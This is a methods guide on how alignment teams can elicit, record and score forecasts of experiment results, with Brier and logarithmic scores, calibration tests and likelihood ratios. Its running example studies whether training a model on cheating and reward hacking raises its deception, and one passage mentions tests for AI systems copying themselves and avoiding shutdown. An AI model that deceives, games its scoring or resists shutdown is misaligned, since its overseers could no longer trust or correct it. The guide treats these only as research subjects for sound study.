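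The results of the three field experiments were still unknown, so DellaVigna and colleagues could show which features changed people's answers but not which made them more accurate. Typed numbers also varied more than slider answers (standard deviation 0.25 versus 0.16). The example team uses typed numbers and has the form reject impossible ones.

### What forecasters should see

The Social Science Prediction Platform's *Forecasting Survey Guide* recommends describing the experiment in one or two pages, explaining clearly how researchers will measure the outcome, and designing the survey to take 10 to 15 minutes. Forecasters should be able to reread the description while they answer.

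They should also see a base rate, but the team finds that published results conflict. Domingues and colleagues found an average shift in deception of 0.408 on their scale for Qwen3-8B, or about 20 percentage points from a starting rate of 50 percent. But they chose datasets already known to cause misalignment, and the cheating data may not cause it. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models after training on insecure code, and both were far larger than Qwen3-8B. They also cite a study that found weak or no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-8B after training on reward hacking. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, which is close to cheating at tests.

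Showing forecasters only the first figure would probably produce higher forecasts than showing them only the others. The team shows all three and explains how each experiment differed from its own. It leaves out the rates of 27 to 35 percent that *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice, because forecasters could not convert overall rates of misaligned answers into a rise in deception.

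Pilot data are usually more relevant than published results, but forecasters who have seen them have an advantage. The team can show everyone the data before they forecast, or collect forecasts both before and after people see the data. Collecting two rounds takes a few more minutes per person and shows how much the pilot changed their forecasts. In its pilot, the team ran one small pair of models and found a rise of 8 points. It chooses two rounds because it wants to know whether such pilots are worth running.

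### Collecting, combining and settling the answers

Each person answers privately before any discussion, because once the project leader has said "I'd expect 20 points", the other forecasts are no longer independent. The team can discuss the forecasts afterwards and let people revise them, as long as it keeps both versions.

DellaVigna and colleagues suggest that 15 to 30 forecasters are enough for projects like theirs. They base this on how precisely the survey measures the forecasters' average opinion, but that average may still be wrong. Few alignment teams can find 15 people for every experiment, but averaging five forecasts already removes much of the individual error. The example team asks three of its members and two outsiders.

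Payment is optional for a group this small, since studies of whether it improves forecasts have had mixed results. DellaVigna and colleagues offered some participants gift cards but did not assign them at random, so their pilot doesn't show whether payment helps. A badly chosen payment rule could distort the answers. Barker, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Training Survey*, offered a fixed payment, by lottery, for forecasts within set bounds of the result. If the bounds were 2.5 points either way, the team member with the distribution above would do best by answering 2.5, which has a 20 percent chance of falling within the bounds, compared with 12.5 percent for the median, 14.

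Each entry needs a date that the forecaster cannot change later. BITSS's *Emerging benefits and insights from a year of forecasting* notes that such a record lets researchers show they collected forecasts before knowing the results. Li and Sreedhar used version control, software that logs every change to a file. Forecasters should also write a sentence or two on their reasons and say which results they have already seen. One outsider writes, "Reward hacking barely affected this model, and I expect the same here." If deception then rises by 20 points, the team will know to question the belief that the reward hacking result would carry over.

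The five people give these answers in the first round:

| Forecaster | Chance of a rise of at least 10 points | Best estimate of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Project leader | 85% | 22 points |
| Second team member | 60% | 14 points |
| Third team member | 55% | 12 points |
| First outsider | 30% | 5 points |
| Second outsider | 70% | 68 points |

The average estimate is 24 points and the median is 14. The median is less sensitive to mistakes, but the average uses the full value of every estimate. The gap comes from the last estimate, a rise that would be impossible if the deception rate started at 50 percent. The organizer asks about it and learns that the outsider forecast the final rate instead of the rise. The corrected estimate is 18 points, which lowers the average to 14, the same as the median. The organizer can make this correction because nobody has seen a result yet, but keeps the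 original entry on record.

Research gives limited guidance on how best to combine forecasts. *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025), a review of 104 papers, compared six methods of using forecasts to choose the better of two policies, including the mean, the median and the share of forecasters who preferred each policy. Some methods beat random guessing, but that is a low standard. The most important step is to choose a method before the results arrive, so that nobody can pick whichever one looks best.

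Someone who made no forecast should decide whether each statement came true, ideally without knowing which models were trained on cheating. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, people checked the judging model on 320 answers without seeing which condition each came from. For one group of experiments, Li and Sreedhar wrote a second scoring program from the preregistered text alone and required it to agree with the first on invented data before they read any real results. A small team can get much of the benefit by making up three sets of results and asking two colleagues to decide which statements are true under each set. If the colleagues disagree, the statements need clearer wording.

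### How forecasts become worthless

A team may change the threshold after a pilot. The example team's pilot showed a rise of 8 points, so somebody may suggest lowering the threshold from 10 to 5. That could be sensible if 5 points would also justify a follow-up project, but it makes a "yes" much more likely. If the team lowers the threshold, it should write a new statement, collect new forecasts and keep the old statement on record.

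Some questions are too easy to be informative. If all five forecasters give a statement at least a 97 percent chance, the result will almost never distinguish between them. Moving the threshold closer to the median forecast usually helps. But a question that only its author considers easy may be worth keeping. Evans and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers handed in "lost" wallets around the world. Economists expected people to return 69 percent of wallets without money and 66 percent of those with $94. The actual shares were 39 and 66 percent, so people were much more likely to return the wallets with money.

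Experiments also change midway. If Qwen3-8B keeps failing to learn the cheating and the team switches to a larger model, the old forecasts no longer apply, even if the questions' wording still fits the new experiment. The team should void them and collect new ones. For smaller changes, such as replacing a broken test question, it can add a dated note and let forecasters revise their answers.

Finally, a forecaster may have seen early results. In a small team, the person running the experiment often sees scores as they come in. Their forecast can still help with planning, but the team should record that it came after early results and leave it out of any test of forecasting ability. Machine learning researchers can also set aside results that nobody has looked at. Li and Sreedhar trained 18 extra models with reserved seeds and did not look at the models' performance, so that they could test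 predictions on them later.

### Preregistration and probabilities

A team that has followed these steps has already written much of a preregistration. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template in which researchers specify in advance the exact model version, prompts, settings, exclusions and analysis, and disclose how many prompts and models they have already tried. If the design depends on early results, they also write down the rule for changing it, such as using harder questions if a pilot model gets more than 90 percent right.

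Preregistration limits what researchers can do with their results, and a probability records what they expect. A team may want both. About 65 percent of Li and Sreedhar's scoreable predictions passed, but because they recorded no probabilities, nobody can tell whether they were well calibrated or badly overconfident. Probabilities alone are not enough either, because a researcher who can still choose the analysis can make a forecast come true.

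Vaccaro quotes economists who doubt that preregistration helps "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment", since anyone can run it again. She replies that when experiments are this cheap and quick, it is easier to try many versions and report one. To show this, she tested whether language models' estimates move toward an arbitrary number they have just seen, using 2,430 combinations of models, prompts, questions and other choices. Depending on the combination, the models showed a stronger effect than people typically do, no effect, or the opposite effect. Her reply is convincing for published claims, but less so for a quick check that only decides what a team does the next day.

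Researchers could also explore freely and preregister only the version that worked. Vaccaro suggests disclosing earlier attempts, which makes cheating riskier but still relies on honesty. Preregistration also burdens honest researchers. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) note in *Reproducibility* that researchers in other fields report more stress and longer projects, though they still recommend it. AI conferences and journals did not require preregistration at the time.

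*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* proposes combining preregistration with a venue that promises to publish the results even if they are negative. This would also help forecasters, because the base rates they look up will be too high if failed experiments stay unpublished.

### What it costs and when to skip it

For the example, a reasonable guess is 90 minutes to write the statements and rules, 15 minutes for each of five forecasters, and 30 minutes to record and settle the answers. That comes to a little over three hours, or about 4 percent of a project that takes one person two weeks. A second experiment of the same kind should take less time, because the team can reuse most of the text. It is uncertain whether collecting forecasts is worth the time, since, as Evans and colleagues point out, there is little evidence on what difference it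 makes.

Many experiments take too little time and compute to justify this full procedure. One of Li and Sreedhar's training runs took about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor. If a run like that would answer the question, and the answer would affect only the next day's work, the team should just run it. The person starting the run can still type one probability and a date, which takes less than a minute and adds to their forecasting record.

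The full procedure makes more sense when a quick run could lead to months of work, or when it tests a hypothesis that the team badly wants to be true. In those cases, the team should collect forecasts before the first run, because seeing the result would influence anyone's forecast.

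## Scoring forecasts and testing for overconfidence in a favored hypothesis

Suppose the example team has finished its experiment and deception rose by 12 points. The first statement, which predicted a rise of at least 10 points, is true, so the project leader, who gave it 85 percent, gets the best score of the five forecasters. If deception had risen by only 9 points, the project leader would have had the worst score, and the outsider who gave it 30 percent would have had the best. One experiment can't show which of them forecasts better, or whether the project leader is overconfident about the team's hypothesis. To find out, the team needs a consistent scoring rule and many more results.

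### Two rules that reward honesty

The two most common scoring rules for probabilities are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The forecasting website Good Judgment Open uses the first and its competitor Metaculus uses the second, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). If *p* is the forecast probability of "yes", and *x* is 1 when the answer is "yes" and 0 when it is "no", then

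Brier score = (*p* − *x*)²,

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome).

Lower is better for both. A forecast of 80 percent gets these scores:

| | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| The result occurs | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | −ln 0.8 = 0.22 |
| The result does not occur | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 | −ln 0.2 = 1.61 |

Published scores may follow other conventions. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) reverses the signs so that higher is better. It also sums the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the Brier score.

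Both rules are strictly proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a teaching note, also lists a rule without this property, the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome. The next table shows the expected score for each possible answer when a researcher believes a result is 80 percent likely.

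| Stated probability | Absolute difference | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 | Infinite |

With the absolute difference, the researcher does best by claiming to be certain. With the other two rules, the honest answer is best. For the Brier score, simple algebra shows why. If a forecaster believes *p* but states *q*, then

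expected Brier score = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first part doesn't depend on what the forecaster says, and the second is zero only if *q* equals *p*.

An improper scoring rule can give its best scores to extremely overconfident forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery demonstrate this with 16,015 records of forecast and actual air pressure in the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast came from five runs of a weather model, and the typical error was 1.55 times as large as the spread of the five runs, so an honest forecast had to be wider than that spread. Gneiting and Raftery compared forecast widths under six rules. Four proper rules gave their best scores to widths of 1.62 to 2.41 times the spread. Two improper rules, which simply reward a high probability at or near the actual value, gave their best scores to widths of 0.05 and 0.02 times the spread, far too narrow for the actual errors.

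The Brier and logarithmic scores differ in practice mainly in how they treat confident errors. Suppose a monitoring tool fails after one forecaster gave that failure a 1 percent chance and another gave it a 0.01 percent chance. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. Gneiting and Raftery describe a result that explains this difference in terms of the probability thresholds at which people act. For example, a team might start a follow-up project if a result is more than 50 percent likely, but delay a release if a dangerous failure is more than 1 percent likely. The Brier score weights all such thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives a 1 percent threshold about 25 times as much weight as a 50 percent threshold.

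The logarithmic score also gives the same total whether one scores a prediction in parts or as a whole. Yudkowsky considers this a reason to prefer it in *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*. One member of the example team gave the experiment a 90 percent chance of producing a valid result, and gave a 60 percent chance that a valid result would be a "yes". If both happen, the logarithmic scores are 0.11 and 0.51, which add up to 0.62, the same as the score for the combined forecast of 54 percent. The Brier scores for the two separate forecasts add up to 0.17, while the combined forecast scores 0.21.

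The Brier score is probably better for a small team's everyday record, because a single typing error or careless forecast of 100 percent can ruin an average logarithmic score. The logarithmic score is more useful for forecasting rare failures and comparing hypotheses.

### What a Brier score is made of

An average Brier score doesn't show whether a forecaster was poorly calibrated, couldn't tell the experiments apart, or just had difficult questions. Meteorologists separate these by grouping forecasts that gave the same probability:

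average Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + outcome uncertainty.

Calibration error and discrimination are both averages over groups of forecasts with the same stated probability, with larger groups given more weight. Calibration error is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its predicted results that occurred. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that share and the overall base rate. Outcome uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

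Ana, Ben and Carla, the invented forecasters from the first example, forecast the same twenty experiments, six of which showed the effect. The outcome uncertainty is therefore 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score | Skill compared with the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (always 30%) | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Ben (10% or 50%) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | +0.19 |
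| Carla (1% or 90%) | 0.084 | 0.04 | 0.254 | −0.21 |

Carla tells the experiments apart as well as Ben does, but she scores worse than Ana and slightly worse than someone who always answers 50 percent. If her colleagues read her 1 percent as 10 percent and her 90 percent as 50 percent, she would get Ben's score. A similar adjustment wouldn't help Ana because, as Yudkowsky points out, it can correct calibration but can't create discrimination.

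Better discrimination can also make up for imperfect calibration. In Yudkowsky's example, someone answers ten yes-or-no questions with 90 percent confidence and gets two wrong. That person is overconfident but has a Brier score of 0.17, while someone who gives 50 percent every time is perfectly calibrated but has a worse score of 0.25.

The last column of the table shows the skill score, which is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to that of a base-rate forecaster. It is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts only as good as the base rate, and negative for worse ones. Ana is the base-rate forecaster here, but she had an unfair advantage, because nobody knew beforehand that exactly 30 percent of the experiments would show the effect. A team should write down its estimate of the base rate before the results arrive and score that estimate like any other forecast.

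Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when they are based on a proper score, so forecasters can sometimes gain by misstating their beliefs. The gain becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows. A team that rewards its forecasters should therefore base the rewards on the plain Brier score and use the skill score only for interpretation.

With small groups, chance alone produces some calibration error. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of ten independent results an 80 percent chance, the expected calibration error is 0.8 × 0.2 / 10, or 0.016. Carla's 0.084 is too large to dismiss as chance, but a team with three or four forecasts in each group will learn very little from this calculation.

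### Scoring ranges and distributions

The simplest check on forecast ranges is coverage, the share of results that fall inside them. But a forecaster can get exactly 80 percent coverage with useless 80 percent ranges, by making four of every five so wide that they must contain the result and choosing a fifth that can't.

The interval score prevents this by charging for both width and misses. For a range from *l* to *u* that should contain the result with probability 1 − *α*,

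interval score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/*α*) × (distance by which the result falls outside the range).

Lower scores are better in this version, and *α* is 0.2 for an 80 percent range, so each point by which the result misses the range adds ten to the score. Suppose the project leader had given a range of 15 to 30 points for the rise in deception, and an outsider had given 0 to 35. The actual rise of 12 points is 3 points outside the project leader's range, so the project leader scores 15 for the width of the range plus 30 for the miss, a total of 45. The outsider's range contains the result, so the outsider scores only its width, 35. If deception had risen by 20 points, the project leader would have scored 15 and the outsider would still have scored 35.

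Forecast ranges can have good coverage and be narrow on average even if they are too narrow when outcomes are hardest to predict. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a process that was easier to predict at some times than at others, and compared three ways of producing 95 percent ranges. Across 100,000 forecasts, all three had coverage very close to 95 percent. The method with the narrowest ranges, averaging 3.79 units wide, had an interval score of 10.64, worse than the 9.55 for a method whose ranges averaged 4.00 units, because it gave tiny ranges when the process was least predictable. An alignment team makes a similar mistake if it gives its narrowest ranges for the models it knows least about.

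A team can score a full distribution by treating each boundary as a separate yes-or-no forecast. The team member who divided 100 percent among six possible results gave a 5 percent chance that the rise in deception would be below 0 points, 25 percent that it would be below 5, 40 percent below 10, 65 percent below 20 and 90 percent below 30. If the actual rise is 12 points, the correct answers are no, no, no, yes and yes, and the average Brier score is 0.07. A rise of 25 points would have scored 0.13, and a fall in deception would have scored 0.39. Scoring every boundary gives credit for being close, whereas a logarithmic score would be the same for rises of 12 and 25 points, because this forecaster gave a 25 percent chance to each of the intervals that contain them.

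### How many forecasts it takes

If six of ten results that a forecaster called 80 percent likely occur, it may look like clear overconfidence. But a calibrated forecaster would see six or fewer successes with probability

P(6 or fewer of 10) = Σ C(10, *k*) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* = 0 to 6, ≈ 0.12.

This is weak evidence, because about one in eight calibrated forecasters would have a record this bad. With the same share over twice as many forecasts, 12 of 20, the probability falls to 0.03.

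Detecting smaller errors takes far more forecasts. The next table shows roughly how many independent forecasts made at 80 percent confidence a team needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting overconfidence with a one-sided test at the 0.05 level.

| Share of results that really occur when the forecaster says 80% | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 30 |
| 70% | about 110 |
| 75% | about 420 |

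A team may discover within a year that its forecasts are far too confident, but few teams will ever be able to tell whether their forecasts are well calibrated or slightly miscalibrated.

This test also works when the forecasts have different probabilities. The team can add up the probabilities, subtract the number of results that occurred, and divide by the standard error, √Σ*p*(1 − *p*). Suppose someone gives five results a 90 percent chance, ten a 70 percent chance and five a 60 percent chance. The expected number that occur is 14.5 out of 20, with a standard error of 1.94. If ten occur, the forecasts were 2.3 standard errors too optimistic.

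To test for overconfidence in general, the team should first restate each forecast as the probability of the answer the forecaster considered more likely, so that a 20 percent chance of "yes" becomes an 80 percent chance of "no". Otherwise, if a forecaster says 95 percent and 5 percent far too often, the errors in the two directions could cancel out.

The team should also decide beforehand which test it will run. If it checks five separate groups of forecasts at the 0.05 level, a calibrated forecaster has about a 23 percent chance of failing at least one test. How confident forecasters feel can't replace a test, since the more confident forecasts on DellaVigna and Vivalt's platform were less accurate.

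These numbers assume independent results, which alignment teams rarely have. Results from the same model or codebase tend to share errors. If the software skips some layers during fine-tuning, as may have happened with Qwen3.8-27B, every forecast of a large effect in that model could fail for the same reason. A judging model that misses half of all deceptive answers would affect every experiment that uses it. If five people forecast the same experiment, their forecasts still cover only one outcome.

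If each experiment contributes *m* statements, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

effective number of cases = total number of statements / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

Twenty statements from four experiments, with five statements each and a correlation of 0.5 between statements from the same experiment, carry about as much information as 20 / 3, or roughly seven, independent statements. If 12 of the 20 come true after forecasts of 80 percent, the gap between forecast and outcome is about 1.3 standard errors, and the probability that a calibrated forecaster would do this badly rises from 0.03 to about 0.1. Few teams will know the correlation, but they can average the gap within each experiment, or within each codebase if several experiments share one, and count each average as a single case.

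### Comparing one's own agenda with everything else

A forecaster may be well calibrated about most experiments but too optimistic about those that could support a favored hypothesis. To detect this, a team needs forecasts for both kinds of experiment. Before the results arrive, someone labels each statement by whether a "yes" would support the team's agenda. If a "no" would support it, the team reverses the statement, so that a 30 percent chance of "yes" becomes a 70 percent chance of support. Suppose a team collects the following record, with each statement from a separate experiment.

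| | Own agenda | Other experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 20 | 20 |
| Average forecast | 75% | 60% |
| Statements that came true | 10 (50%) | 11 (55%) |
| Gap | 25 points | 5 points |
| Standard error of the gap | 9.7 points | 11.0 points |
| Gap in standard errors | 2.6 | 0.5 |

The team was too optimistic about its own agenda. If every forecast had been 75 percent and well calibrated, the probability of ten or fewer successes would have been only 0.014. The team's other forecasts were nearly right, so it might conclude that commitment to the hypothesis distorted its judgment.

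That conclusion requires comparing the two gaps, which differ by 20 points. The standard error of this difference is √(9.7² + 11.0²), or 14.6 points, so the gaps differ by only 1.4 standard errors, which could easily happen by chance. The team might be overconfident about everything and have been lucky with the other experiments. The team would need about 84 statements of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 20 points with a two-sided test.

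The team also gave experiments on its own agenda higher probabilities, and an overconfident forecaster usually has larger gaps at higher probabilities whatever the subject. The team may also have chosen those experiments because their pilots looked best, in which case some disappointment would be normal. Comparing only forecasts with similar probabilities would partly solve the first problem but leave fewer cases.

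A better comparison uses outsiders' forecasts of the same own-agenda statements. Suppose outsiders with the same information gave those twenty statements an average probability of 58 percent. A difficult set of experiments or a run of bad luck would affect both groups' gaps equally, so neither could explain why the team's forecasts were 17 points higher. The study of clinical investigators' optimism lacked such a comparison.

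A small gap doesn't prove that a team is unbiased, because researchers who can still adjust the analysis can make their optimistic forecasts come true.

### Forecasts from rival hypotheses

Calibration concerns people's judgment, but a team usually also wants to know whether its hypothesis is true. A result is evidence for one hypothesis over another to the extent that it was more likely under the first.

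Suppose that under one hypothesis, training on cheating teaches a model a general disposition to deceive, and a large rise in deception has a 90 percent chance. Under a rival hypothesis, the model mostly learns a narrow trick, and the same rise has a 30 percent chance. If the rise occurs, the result favors the first hypothesis by 0.9 / 0.3, or 3 to 1. If it doesn't, the result favors the rival by 0.7 / 0.1, or 7 to 1. The absence of a rise is the stronger evidence because the first hypothesis made a rise so likely.

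These likelihood ratios multiply when the experiments are independent. If the rise occurs in two experiments but not in a third, the combined ratio is 3 × 3 / 7, or about 1.3 to 1. The three results together barely favor either hypothesis, though supporters who count two successes out of three would think the evidence was on their side.

Multiplying one's starting odds by the ratio gives the new odds. Someone who initially considered the first hypothesis a quarter as likely as its rival would still consider it slightly less likely after one success, at odds of 3 to 4. Gneiting and Raftery show that the difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between their forecasts. A team that keeps logarithmic scores can therefore compare hypotheses without any extra work.

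In late 2021, the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky publicly disagreed about whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano's account of the bet, gives his own probability as 8 percent and Yudkowsky's as at least 16 percent, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16. If an AI succeeded, the result would favor Yudkowsky's forecast by 2 to 1, or one bit of evidence. Failure would favor Christiano's by only 0.92 / 0.84, or 1.1 to 1, which is about an eighth of a bit.

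Willison reported in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* that an OpenAI model reached that standard in July 2025, on the year's problems, under the same time limits as human contestants and without tools or internet access. Christiano confirmed that the answer was yes. Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Christiano's, but neither was good. Yudkowsky's Brier score was 0.71 and Christiano's was 0.85, where lower is better, and a forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25. A likelihood ratio shows only which of two forecasts was better, so a hypothesis can keep beating a poor rival and still predict poorly.

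Christiano doubted that the bet was strong evidence about the two men's larger views on AI. He noted that it compared a few hours of thought by each man, and that he had never worked in the field. After the result, one commenter admitted losing track of which models had led to the disagreement. An alignment team can avoid this by writing down why each hypothesis implies the probability given for the result. If several supporters of a hypothesis independently derive very different probabilities from it, the hypothesis probably doesn't predict the result at all.

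### Hypotheses that allow almost anything

A vague hypothesis can be consistent with every result and still lose probability to a more precise one. In an example from Yudkowsky's essay, an experiment produces a whole number from 0 to 99. A precise hypothesis gives 51 a 90 percent chance, while a vague one spreads 90 percent evenly across the fifties, giving each number 9 percent. A result of 51 is consistent with both hypotheses but favors the precise one by 10 to 1.

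Precise hypotheses aren't more likely to be true just because they are precise. Yudkowsky points out that there are ten times as many precise hypotheses of this kind as vague ones, so each precise one should perhaps start with a tenth of the probability of a vague one. A single result of 51 would then make the two equally probable. If three experiments gave 52, 51 and 58, the results would favor the vague hypothesis by several hundred to one.

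In *How do you feel about LessWrong these days*, a discussion on a forum that many alignment researchers use, participants disagreed about whether this argument applies to theories of AI risk. Alex Turner, who led the maze experiments, complained that many standard ideas in alignment make no testable predictions until AI starts advancing extremely fast. Another participant replied that he expected AI to look great "until it explodes". Turner argued that a hypothesis that spreads its probability over many outcomes must lose credit to one that predicts current results more sharply. The reply was that both views would probably predict the same near-term results, so neither would gain credit.

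Both arguments are mathematically correct, but they make different assumptions. Suppose Turner's view implies a 90 percent chance for each of ten near-term results, and the rival view implies 50 percent for each. If nine of the ten occur, the results favor Turner's view by about 40 to 1. But if supporters of the rival view also assign each result 90 percent, because they know as much about current models, the ratio is 1 whatever happens. Another commenter compared this to judging a theory of Go by how well it predicts chess moves.

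Turner denied that the two views agreed about the near term. He recalled predicting in a conversation that directly editing a model's activations would work, while the other participant expected it to fail. If Turner remembered correctly, the result should count in his favor, but hindsight bias may have distorted his memory.

If two views give a near-term result the same probability, they also give its absence the same probability, so neither outcome favors one view over the other. People who say that well-behaved models are no evidence against their theory of AI risk can't count badly behaved models as evidence for it, unless they gave the bad behavior a higher probability than their rivals did. They can commit to this in writing by recording their rivals' probabilities as their own for each experiment.

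One defender of such a theory considered demands for immediate bets unfair, because people who expect no early warning must either take a bet they are likely to lose or look evasive. The complaint is reasonable when someone else sets the terms of the bet, but it is a weaker reason for refusing to give any probabilities, since a forecaster who expects an ordinary result can say so.

### When opponents look for a test together

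In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views look together for evidence that could change their minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one that ran for eight weeks in 2023. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), later appeared in *Risk Analysis*.

The project included eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven skeptics. The concerned participants were experts in the field, and nine of the skeptics were generalist superforecasters. Participants read background material and discussed whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their views on that risk.

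| | Median forecast at the start | Median forecast at the end | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 31 hours |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 80 hours |

The groups barely converged, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to the greater attention AI risk received after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement.

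One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar organization would discover dangerous abilities in an AI system, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would narrow the disagreement between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points on average, or by about 5 percent. This figure comes from participants' own predictions of how they would change their minds, and those predictions may be wrong.

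This supports the claim that rival views can largely agree about near-term results, though the agreement was not complete. Skeptics expected to become more worried if tests found dangerous abilities, and the concerned group expected to become less worried if years passed without them. A group that says its theory has no near-term consequences should explain why these participants could find some.

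The gap between the groups was not enormous in terms of likelihood ratios. To move from 0.12 percent to about 20 percent, a skeptic would need evidence of roughly 200 to 1, which five independent results at 3 to 1 would provide. The participants couldn't find such results. The questions that would most inform the skeptics, about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power, mostly differed from those that would most inform the concerned group, which cared more about progress in alignment research. Rosenberg and colleagues also don't know how strongly the answers will be correlated, so several results in the same direction may provide much less evidence than they would if they were independent.

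An alignment team has an easier task, because its members can disagree about experiments that take only weeks. A supporter and a critic of the favored hypothesis can each propose experiments and give probabilities for the results, then agree on a resolution rule. If their probabilities never differ much, the results won't settle their disagreement, however many experiments they run.

### Two recorded predictions that failed

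A written record can help even without an opponent, as one researcher's 2026 test of a favored hypothesis in this field shows. The researcher studied small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to learn which facts about a sequence they represent internally. The hypothesis was that a network represents a fact if, and only if, it needs that fact to predict what comes next.

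The results from the first five types of data mostly fitted the hypothesis. A network trained on Bach's music, for example, represented how the melody lines moved but not the position of the beat, which it didn't need. The researcher had recorded no predictions for these five, but for the next two published predictions in a dated public code repository before training the networks.

| Data | Fact about the sequence | Prediction | Result |
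|---|---|---|---|
| Paths through mazes | Starting square | Absent: at most 10 points above an untrained network | 15 points: failed |
| Records from a web server | Size of the first response | Present: at least 10 points | 17 points: came true |
| Records from a web server | Number of large responses so far | Absent: at most 10 points | 22 points after a correction: failed |

The points measure how much more accurately a simple classifier could read the fact from the trained network than from an untrained one. After the maze result, the researcher conceded that the record left no room for reinterpretation and adopted a weaker version of the hypothesis. The new version added that networks also carry forward facts stated at a fixed place in the input, whether or not those facts are useful. It correctly predicted the second result in the table, but not the third.

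The researcher counts two successes out of two for the new idea about carrying facts forward. One is the maze result that inspired the idea, so only the other success tests it. The experiments on all seven types of data also used the same network design and much of the same code, so their results are less independent than the variety of data suggests.

The predictions had exact thresholds but no probabilities, which limits what anyone can learn from the failures. If the researcher had given each failed prediction a 90 percent chance and a rival hypothesis had given it 30 percent, the two failures together would favor the rival by 49 to 1. If the researcher had given each 55 percent instead, the ratio would be about 2.4 to 1. Afterwards, the researcher gave the remaining claim a roughly 40 percent chance of surviving the next serious test.

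### Good scores for bad reasons

Forecasters can improve their scores by choosing easy questions. Someone who gives twenty statements a 95 percent chance and is right about nineteen has a Brier score of 0.05, far better than Ben's 0.17. But a base-rate forecaster would have got the same score, so the skill score is zero. Gneiting and Raftery recommend comparing forecasters' scores directly only if they forecast the same set of events. Somebody other than the forecasters should choose the questions, and everyone should answer all of them. If someone skips a question, the team can enter the written base rate as that person's forecast.

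Forecasters might also hedge toward 50 percent to avoid looking foolish. A proper scoring rule penalizes this. Someone who correctly believes that a result is 90 percent likely but says 60 has an expected Brier score of 0.18 instead of 0.09, where lower is better. A test for overconfidence alone would not detect hedging, because the results a hedger calls likely happen more often than forecast. The team should therefore look for gaps in both directions and report discrimination as well. Moving closer to 50 percent does, however, improve the forecasts of someone whose 90 percent predictions come true 70 percent of the time.

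Proper scores don't ensure honest forecasts if people care about something else more than their score. A researcher who needs funding may gain more from announcing a 90 percent chance of success than they lose from a bad score two years later. Showing forecasts only to the organizer until the result is known reduces this temptation.

The hardest objection to answer is that someone can forecast small results very well while holding a completely wrong theory. An engineer who has fine-tuned hundreds of models may predict deception rates accurately from pilot runs yet be wrong about why models deceive. The good record shows that the engineer's forecasts are useful, but it supports the engineer's explanation only where a rival explanation would have led to different forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open a similar question about how much people should trust a group's forecast for 2100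 if that group turns out to be mostly right about AI in 2030.

A researcher with a correct theory can still have a terrible forecasting record if they overestimate the statistical power of every experiment. A team should therefore score forecasters separately from the hypotheses behind their forecasts. An overconfident project leader needs to state lower probabilities, but the team has a reason to abandon the leader's hypothesis only if a rival hypothesis predicted the same results better.

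## Using forecasts to choose which experiments to run

When a team uses its forecasts to decide what to test, overconfidence can make it skip useful experiments as well as worsen its forecasting score. A project leader who is almost sure that a technique works sees little reason to check it. Decision theory provides a way to calculate how much that check would have been worth.

### What a test is worth

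The value of information is how much a team can expect an experiment to improve a decision. *Value of Information* (Minelli and Baio, 2015) recommends using this measure to set priorities in medical research. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises on treatments, had been using it for over a decade by then.

Suppose an alignment team has to decide whether to adopt a safety technique. Adopting it gains 100 units if it works and loses 60 if it doesn't, perhaps because the team would drop another safeguard to make room for it. Not adopting it gains and loses nothing. If *p* is the chance that the technique works, then

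expected value of adopting without a test = 100*p* − 60(1 − *p*) = 160*p* − 60.

This is positive when *p* is above 37.5 percent, so without a test, the team should adopt the technique above that point and reject it below. With a perfect test, the team would adopt the technique only if it works, which has an expected value of 100*p*. The test is worth the difference between 100*p* and the value of the best choice without it.

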